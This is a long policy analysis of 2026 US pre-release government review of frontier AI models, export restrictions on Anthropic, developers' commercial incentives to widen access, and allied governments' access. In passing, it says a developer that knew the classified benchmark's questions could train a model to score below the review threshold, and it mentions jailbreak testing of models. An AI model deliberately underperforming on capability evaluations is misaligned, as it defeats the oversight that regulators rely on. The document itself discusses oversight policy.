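The government did get a new classifier and promises from Anthropic to share models and jailbreak information earlier. It may value the promises more, because they apply to future models and because other companies saw what happened to Anthropic. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers had learned BIS could restrict their models if they ignored the voluntary review process in President Trump's June executive order.

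## Government review before release

The voluntary review that Kessler mentioned comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the government's letter to Anthropic. The order invites developers to show the government their most capable models before other outsiders get access. It states that it does not create compulsory licensing, but critics on the left and the right say the government is running a licensing system anyway.

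### The steps in the order

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process.

1. **Benchmark.** Agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations. They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. **Designation.** A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
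3. **Government access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to accept terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. **Partner selection.** The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access.

The order contains no step for public release. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, although JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes them as a period before release to the public. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September, but nothing in the order lets it postpone the November date. The order also doesn't specify how the 30 days would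 work for a developer that skips the partner stage.

Under the licensing clause, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore can't use the section to create one, but they can still use their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department, for example, used export law to restrict Anthropic's models.

The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* collects comments from a think tank that broadly supports the order. In it, Theo Bearman argues that the threshold should also take account of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. O'Brien wants the NSA to consider models that a company keeps for its own staff. Such models might never reach step 3, because the 30 days are tied to a release.

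### Why officials want early access

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, says early access will strengthen cybersecurity and promote secure innovation. With early access, government experts can test a new model for dangerous abilities and use it to find flaws in government systems. The order also directs agencies to strengthen those systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. Developers justify their partner programmes with the same argument, that defenders should get access first.

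Thirty days would also give testers more time than they often get. Bearman points out that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers allow them. When Anthropic released Fable, for example, the UK AISI testers were still extending their jailbreak of it. But agencies would have to fit both the testing and the defensive work into that month.

This can delay releases. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. If a developer releases a new leading model every three months, a 30-day wait takes up a third of the time between releases, unless it overlaps with the developer's own tests.

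### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government first held back a public launch in this way before it had finished the framework. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. After it showed officials the models' capabilities and its launch plans, they asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the change as "bad news" when he announced it.

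In a statement quoted by The National, OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability within weeks. It said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, and that it would meanwhile work with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

It isn't clear how much control officials had over the list of partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government vetted them. OpenAI's statement says only that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials approved each name or merely received a list.

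On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The models became public the next day, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. The request had therefore delayed the launch by 13 days.

This went further than the order, which provides for government access before partners get a model but does not mention delaying public release. What the delay achieved is also unclear. Anthropic had to fix a specific problem before Fable could return, but OpenAI's statement, as quoted in The National, names no standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet.

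### Who chooses the partners

In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the latest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made those decisions through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said future rollouts would need explicit government approval for each partner. CNBC also reported that the White House would give this approval through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse where the government and companies find and fix software flaws together.

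A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that any testing or meetings were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". This is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.6 preview, in which OpenAI changed the timing and scope at the government's request, although the official could reply that OpenAI was free to refuse.

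The prediction about partner approval seems to have come only partly true. By December, Anthropic's published conditions for its Mythos models mentioned a review with the US government only for the top tier. Officials may still have privately influenced which other customers got access, but they probably did not individually approve the thousands of users in OpenAI's programme.

### What is known of the framework

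Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings.

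*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. People briefed on the meetings said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. The order calls for a threshold, so the classified benchmark may contain a definition they weren't shown.

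Officials told companies to submit models that were as close to launch as possible, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Reviewers can then test the safeguards that customers will encounter, but the developer has little time to fix a serious problem without delaying the launch. Fortune also reports that a mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, will run the review. A developer could therefore have trouble finding out who made a decision.

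The framework leaves out open-weight models, for which a check before release is arguably most useful because developers can't recall them. Some of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to seek the US government's approval. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials said they might include open models later.

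The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*. On 29 September, six technology companies had signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and audits, introduced by the White House. Officials and the signatories met on 3 December and set dates for carrying it out, including a 31 December deadline for each company to hire an external auditor. CNA's report on the meeting, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), doesn't explain how the accord fits with the June framework.

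### The reasons for secrecy

Mitchell reports that defenders of the secrecy gave two reasons for it: national security, and the fact that the framework is still evolving.

National security is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. The test questions could reveal attack methods, and a developer that knew them could train its model to score below the threshold. But these risks don't explain why the government can't publish who runs the review, how long it takes or how officials choose partners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell there is "no good reason to hide how the program works".

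The second reason is weaker, because agencies often publish rules and revise them later. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which the tests stay classified but developers can use a public measure of computing power or capability to tell whether to expect a review.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, has requested the framework under freedom-of-information law. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish it.

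### Whether this is licensing in fact

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts, the government can refuse, and the company faces a penalty if it goes ahead anyway. A well-run system also has published rules and a way to appeal. The table compares these features with the order and with events in the summer of 2026.

| Feature of licensing | Under the order | In practice |
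|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | Not required | OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly a day after the reported "green light" |
| Power to refuse | None | The Commerce Department used export law to stop Fable three days after its launch |
| Penalty for going ahead | None | The Commerce letter threatened Anthropic with penalties, but under a different law |
| Published rules | Threshold is classified | Framework unpublished |
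| Appeal | No rights enforceable in court | No court ruled on the Anthropic order |

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. OpenAI may have agreed to the preview voluntarily, but it had just seen the government act against Anthropic. The Center calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model. It doesn't oppose all government restrictions, and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

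The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. The post says its author called the order an involuntary licensing system when Trump signed it, before the government had restricted either company. It also says that nobody knows what a developer has to do to get approval, and that the administration doesn't seem to know either.

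The administration says it is working with industry, not controlling it. In its fact sheet, it cites the clause on licensing, contrasts the order with President Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and says it doesn't pick winners and losers. On this reading, officials gave OpenAI their opinion and the company decided what to do.

The best evidence against that reading is that Kessler, speaking to Congress, threatened developers who ignored the voluntary review. Such a threat makes the review hard to refuse, whatever the order says about licensing.

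But the critics' case rests mainly on two episodes from before the framework was finished, and the delay in one of them lasted less than two weeks. No developer is publicly known to have refused a request under the finished framework, so there is no public case that shows whether refusal carries a penalty. The GPT-5.6 preview worked much like a short licensing delay, but it doesn't show that every later release needed permission.

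Passing the review may also protect a developer less than a licence would, because a company with a written licence could at least cite its terms. Fable's reported approval before launch didn't protect it from the export order.

### Secret criteria and favouritism

Under the order, the director of the NSA helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that this leaves nobody outside government with the expertise to catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but they already work for defence agencies, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

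There are also no published criteria for trusted partners. The Federation proposes that NIST, the standards agency, write criteria based on what an organisation does. A water utility could then show that it qualified or find out why it was rejected.

Without criteria, officials can favour their friends and outsiders can't easily detect it. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. The government could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but deny it to the Democratic National Committee, or it could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested.

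The evidence that the administration favours some developers over others is mixed. It was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts when it restricted the company's models, which looks bad. But it also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had signed a Pentagon contract, and Anthropic was among the companies that saw a draft of the framework. Published criteria would help the administration too, because it can't easily show now that a decision was fair.

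### An advantage for companies that know the rules

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing a draft of the framework by late July, according to Coleman. They could object to terms that didn't suit them and start preparing before anyone else. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of these discussions. However, Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) says that various smaller companies attended the 4 August meeting, so the exclusion wasn't complete.

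Few small developers have a closed model good enough to be covered, so the disadvantage may not matter to most of them. But a developer about to build its first such model may not know whom to contact or when, and it could finish preparing its launch before learning that officials want a month with the model. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a related industry worry that companies that weren't briefed will stay out of the review because they know too little about it. The government would then miss some of the models it wants to test.

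### No decision to appeal

A company that disagrees with the review has little to challenge in court. The order creates no enforceable rights, and a request to delay a launch isn't a formal refusal. If the company agrees to the delay, the government can say the company made the decision. OpenAI's customers would have had a similar problem challenging the GPT-5.6 preview.

An export-control letter is at least a legal order, so Legion LegalTech had something to challenge. Even with such a letter, the Institute for Law & AI complains that Anthropic got no due process and argues that Congress should pass a law designed for frontier AI. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to guarantee access to the courts and suggests that Congress itself might be able to override a restriction.

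### Dependence on companies' goodwill

The review works only if developers take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Congressman Don Beyer criticised the order because it still lets companies release powerful models. His criticism is nearly the opposite of the complaint about licensing, but both can be right. The government has a lot of influence over an American company that wants federal contracts and fears export controls, but very little over a developer in Beijing.

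*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That desire could change with a new president or a dispute over a contract. The framework may also discourage companies from testing thoroughly and volunteering what they find, because evidence of a dangerous ability could delay a release.

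Even with full cooperation, a review of nearly finished models would come too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a more rule-based approach. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI. It grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they released in June.

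That draft included reporting duties, mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protections and possible civil penalties, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's requirements for large developers applied to those with more than $500 million in gross revenue.

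A revenue threshold is a crude measure of danger, since a small laboratory could build a model that is very good at hacking. The classified benchmark is better at identifying such a model, and the NSA may know about attacks that a private auditor doesn't. But a developer can check whether its revenue exceeds the threshold, and its duties under such a law wouldn't depend on its relationship with the White House. Congress could combine the two by keeping the tests classified and writing the procedure, time limits and a right of appeal into law.

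The bill may change considerably. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December, Trahan was rewriting it to allow stricter state laws and expand safety incident reporting. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Her party won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the bill's chances, but a president who prefers voluntary agreements could still veto it.

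## Commercial pressure to widen access

A developer that restricts a model gives up sales but still has to pay for training it, and competitors can win the customers it turns away. Developers widened access several times in 2026, usually citing better safeguards or the needs of defenders. Competition and revenue also gave them reasons to widen access, so it is often hard to tell which reason mattered most.

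### What a restriction costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model costs $2 billion to train and could bring in $1 billion a month for eight months, until a better model replaces it. Suppose also that running it for customers costs 40% of that revenue.

| Release | Sales | Left after running costs | Left after training costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | $8 billion | $4.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
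| To everyone, with safeguards that drive away 5% of sales | $7.6 billion | $4.56 billion | $2.56 billion |
| To everyone after a two-month delay | $6 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Only to partners, who buy a tenth as much | $0.8 billion | $0.48 billion | A loss of $1.52 billion |

The delay cuts sales by a quarter but profit by 43%, because training costs the same either way. Selling only to partners doesn't cover the cost of training, although the developer can still use the model for its own research. Safeguards that annoy a few customers cost much less. This may be one reason Anthropic and OpenAI both came to sell a public version with tight safeguards and one with looser safeguards to vetted users.

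Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, or $15 billion a year, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic can use that capacity for other models while it restricts one, but it needs many paying customers to cover the bill.

Some lost customers are easier to win back than others. Tunguz observes that coding tools have usually let developers swap models, while business software increasingly comes with one model built in. A programmer who picks a rival's model from a menu can switch back the next day, but a software company that builds its product around that model takes all of its users with it, possibly for years.

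### How access widened in 2026

Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June. Anthropic said more defenders needed the model. The new members included water utilities, which supports this explanation, since a company interested only in revenue would probably have picked richer customers. Need is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision in October to open its Mythos models to lower tiers, because small defenders had needed help in April too. By October, Anthropic had a verification programme that could handle more applicants, and its competitor OpenAI had thousands of approved users, so both safeguards and competition could explain the timing.

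**Public versions.** In August, Claude Fable 5 began answering more biology questions, which Anthropic credited to a retrained classifier. Anthropic relied on its own tests, in which the classifier sent far fewer requests to a weaker model. In September, Anthropic also let Fable look for software flaws, partly by changing which uses it allowed. Customers welcome fewer blocked requests whether the classifier has become more accurate or the rules have loosened. To show that its safeguards have improved, a developer also has to show that they still stop as many attacks.

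Mythos 5.2 launched at a per-token price 68% below that of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer model may be cheaper to run, and Anthropic may also have wanted to match competitors or attract smaller customers. It isn't possible to tell from the prices alone which of these reasons applied.

Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as the public Fable 5.2, so Anthropic earns the same rate from a rejected Mythos applicant who buys Fable instead. It loses the sale only if Fable's classifiers block so much of the customer's work that the customer goes elsewhere. Anthropic therefore has more commercial reason to loosen those classifiers than to relax its checks on Mythos applicants.

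### Why companies find it hard to restrict alone

The table shows a simplified choice facing two companies with equally capable models. The invented scores combine profit with the harm each company suffers from misuse, such as lawsuits and lost trust. Company A's score comes first.

| | B restricts | B sells widely |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **A sells widely** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

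If B restricts, A scores 7 by selling widely and 6 by restricting. If B sells widely, A scores 3 by doing the same and 1 by restricting. Selling widely is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both sell widely and score 3, although each would score 6 if both restricted.

A law that punished reckless releases could change this. Suppose it cut the score for being the only company to sell widely from 7 to 5. A would then do best to restrict access if it expected B to restrict too. If A expected B to sell widely, it would still do best to sell widely as well, so each company would need some assurance that the other would restrict.

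Companies also face this choice again with every new model. A company that sells widely while its rival restricts gains one point now, but loses three in every later round if the rival stops restricting in response. This gives each company a good reason to keep restricting if it can see what the other is doing, but often it can't, because a developer can loosen a classifier without announcing it. A third company can also ignore the arrangement, especially one that publishes its weights.

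### Anthropic's policy change of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe, according to Semafor. This applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped the commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) cites a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

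Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that the government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. RAND's report on securing weights describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible".

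The new promises depend on what competitors do. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Its promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

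| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can |
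| A competitor with weak protections is close behind | No promise to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing |

In the third situation, A restricts access while B sells widely. This is where a firm promise would cost A the most, and where the public would most want one. Anthropic decides for itself which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

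The competitive argument is reasonable, but any developer could use it, because every company can regard itself as more responsible than its rivals. If they all accept it, none of them pauses. Anthropic's experience also suggests that some restrictions are manageable. It says it introduced, on its own and at reasonable cost, its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and it writes in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

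About six weeks after the change, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, although the policy didn't require it to. A company can evidently restrict a model on its own for a few months without a binding promise. This is easier for a company that is ahead of its competitors, but Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the April update clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances. But this freedom gives competitors much less assurance than a commitment would, and they need that assurance before they restrict their own models.

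### Slowing down together

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss it. An agreement could move both companies to the better outcome in the payoff table. But competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to hold back their products.

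Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US competition and consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He did not name Anthropic and said he was giving his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also accused the leading companies of trying to shape the rules in their own favour. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for an exemption.

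Several antitrust experts pointed out that US authorities already allow companies to share information about cybersecurity. That permission probably covers warnings about a jailbreak or a stolen account. An agreement on when to release models is different because it would directly limit what customers can buy.

Ferguson's warning is about companies that lobby for rules, and it applies less well to a company that restricts its own model. A rule that requires expensive audits can hurt a small competitor more than a large one, but if Anthropic refuses to sell Mythos, the small competitor gains potential customers. The warning applies more strongly if a company restricts its model and then cites the danger to demand rules for everyone, though the danger may still be real.

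In August, Ferguson had described competition between model developers as "pretty ferocious", pointing to new models almost every week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). In such a market, a company would struggle to keep rivals out just by withholding its own model, and would find it expensive to restrict access for long.

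Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ferguson later opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. A deception case could test whether a developer's safety claims are true, which would help customers who currently have to trust the developer.

### OpenAI and Cursor

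The dispute over Cursor shows how hard it can be to separate safety from competition. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November, and said it would not provide future models such as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It had some grounds for this. OpenAI said Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk took over, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

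But OpenAI had a commercial motive too. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX wanted Cursor so that it could compete with coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together. The analyst firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that OpenAI was using access as a way to compete and that the withdrawal strengthened Codex.

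The terms of the cut-off don't settle the question. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API keys. Each would have been bound by OpenAI's standard terms, but their requests might still have passed through software that SpaceX owned. This was a large gap if OpenAI's main worry was that SpaceX would collect its models' answers.

Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. He also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Tunguz notes that Anthropic increased the amount of Claude available through Cursor on the day Truell responded. OpenAI's restriction had given Anthropic an opportunity, much like the one company B gets in the table.

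OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended access when the deadline came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the tool Grok Build. Access widened, because Grok Build now offered the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, as well as technical progress by both companies.

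The mention of outputs suggests that OpenAI was worried about distillation, which a good technical control could have solved. OpenAI may also have used the cut-off to push for better terms. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, or that SpaceX hoped to sell it computing power, but Clubic stresses that nothing confirms either idea. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported that neither company disclosed the financial terms. SpaceX was still the owner OpenAI had said it couldn't trust, so the case for the new agreement rests on protections that are vague and that outsiders can't inspect.

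### Rationing computing power

A developer might also call a model too dangerous to sell when the real reason is that the developer lacks the computing power to serve everyone. This is plausible for Mythos Preview, which was expensive and initially went to only about 50 organisations. A shortage of computing power could have made it much easier for the company to accept a safety restriction.

A shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for the restrictions on the later models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same weights, so the same request should need roughly as much computing power on either, yet Anthropic sold Fable to anyone and restricted Mythos. A company short of computing power can cap usage or raise prices, and has no reason to check customers' identities.

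Timing could provide better evidence of why a developer restricted a model. If the developer opened the model to everyone just after adding a large data centre, without changing its safeguards, a shortage of computing capacity would be a likelier reason for the restriction than safety.

### Where customers went in June

The Fable shutdown could have pushed customers towards open-weight models, which no developer or government can switch off remotely. Sakana, a competing Japanese developer, advertised a model as free of export-control risk. The advertisement shows that Sakana expected customers to be worried, but it is not evidence that many of them switched.

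The shutdown was also a poor test of customers' loyalty. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have rebuilt their products around it. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed online, so many customers could return to the model they had used the week before. Fable was back in less than three weeks, which gave large companies very little time to test and install a replacement.

In other disputes, customers' alternatives were mostly closed models. Xiaopai Liu, the businessman who lost nearly 20 Claude accounts, was considering Google's Gemini, and Cursor users who expected to lose OpenAI's models could have picked Claude. A customer who needs the best available model may prefer another closed one even after losing access once. If use of open-weight models jumped after 12 June and stayed high after Fable returned on 1 July, that would be good evidence that customers had moved to them.

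Customers may find it easier to leave in future because Nvidia is paying to improve the alternatives. Tunguz lists its $13 billion purchase of Hugging Face, $7 billion for the model developer Poolside's "model factory" and a five-year, $26 billion commitment to open-weight models. He sees this spending as a defence against Nvidia's own cloud customers. If a few closed developers and cloud platforms controlled all the best models, Nvidia would depend on a handful of powerful buyers for its chips. Open-weight models let many more companies run their own AI, and most of those companies would need chips.

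## Requests and objections from other governments

A government may have more at stake than a private customer when it loses access to a model. The customer can usually buy a similar one, but the government has to protect banks, hospitals and power grids that run much the same software as everyone else. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU member states demanded access. The model had found flaws in systems that their banks and public services relied on, but no European institution could see the findings, according to The Next Web.

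Foreign governments get some protection even without access to the models. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Lyon gets the same update as one in Ohio. But the American companies in Project Glasswing are unlikely to check software France wrote for its own tax office. British ministers say such checks are worthwhile. In two government pilots, frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to a speech reported in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

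Governments also worry about who else has the model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Even a close ally might want to know what Mythos could do to its own networks.

### What foreign institutions received

The table shows the main grants reported in 2026.

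| Recipient | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release | Voluntary, for testing; no Mythos 5.1 at launch |
| European Commission's AI Office | GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May | Part of an OpenAI programme for the EU |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | GPT-5.6-Cyber, then GPT-6 Astra; Mythos 5 in September | No Mythos 5.1 |
| NATO, and organisations in Japan, India, Canada and 11 other named countries | Places in Project Glasswing, in June | Defensive use only |

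The last row comes from a Financial Times list that Business Today (2026) repeated. Most of the recipients named are companies, such as Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. The list therefore shows that some organisations in Japan, India and Canada received access, but not that those countries' governments could use the model.

Being on the list didn't guarantee quick access either. ENISA was on it but waited until September for access. Other new members may also have had little time with Mythos before the US order of 12 June, which came less than two weeks after the expansion.

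The US government had resisted wider access even before that order. In early May, Anthropic wanted to admit more organisations, including some in Japan, but the White House objected. Its reasons included security and a fear that extra users would leave too little computing power for the US government, according to a Nikkei report summarised in Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*. The concern about computing power does not depend on whether Japan can be trusted.

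### The UK's testing institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Mythos Preview before its release. At the end of May, it was still the only body outside the US known to have had access, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. However, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model.

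On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the UK's safety testing institute out of its pre-release testing. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for this.

Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US agencies had tested them. An official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners got a model, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Yet the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Either US agencies had already tested Astra by then, or the policy was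 newer than the official suggested.

On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had kept its early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute regained access after 17 days, which matches the time between the first press reports of the request and the first reports of its reversal. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days. It may have been longer, because Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

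Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. When asked whether it would last, he said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He was right to be cautious, because neither developers nor Washington have to keep sharing models with the institute, although its expertise is useful to both and gives Britain some influence.

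### How the EU got Mythos

The European Commission spent weeks asking for Mythos without success. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to the Commission's AI Office and to European governments and businesses, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

At the end of May, Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems while ENISA used the model (Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*). Such access is difficult for a government to accept because a developer needs to monitor how customers use a dangerous model, but a security agency looking for flaws in its own networks doesn't want a foreign company to see them.

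Anthropic also told the Commission that it needed US permission, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. The June order then stopped all foreign access. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version, but it had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*).

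Unlike Britain, the EU could enforce rules for the most capable general-purpose models from 2 August, under its AI Act. A Commission spokesperson had said in the spring that the EU would use these powers to get access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP. Anthropic provided access about five weeks after the powers took effect, so the threat may have helped, though the Commission hasn't said so.

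The EU's power under the Act covers only models that a company puts on the EU market. Anthropic could argue that Mythos 5.1 wasn't one of them because it offered the model only to US organisations. A company may also be unable to obey the EU if US law forbids exporting the model.

### Allied reactions to the June order

The order barred citizens of close allies on the same terms as everyone else. The Commission responded that security was a shared problem and that measures shouldn't discriminate against partners, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Minval Politika. One member complained in the House of Lords that the White House had gone from no AI regulation to total control with less than 90 minutes' notice (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

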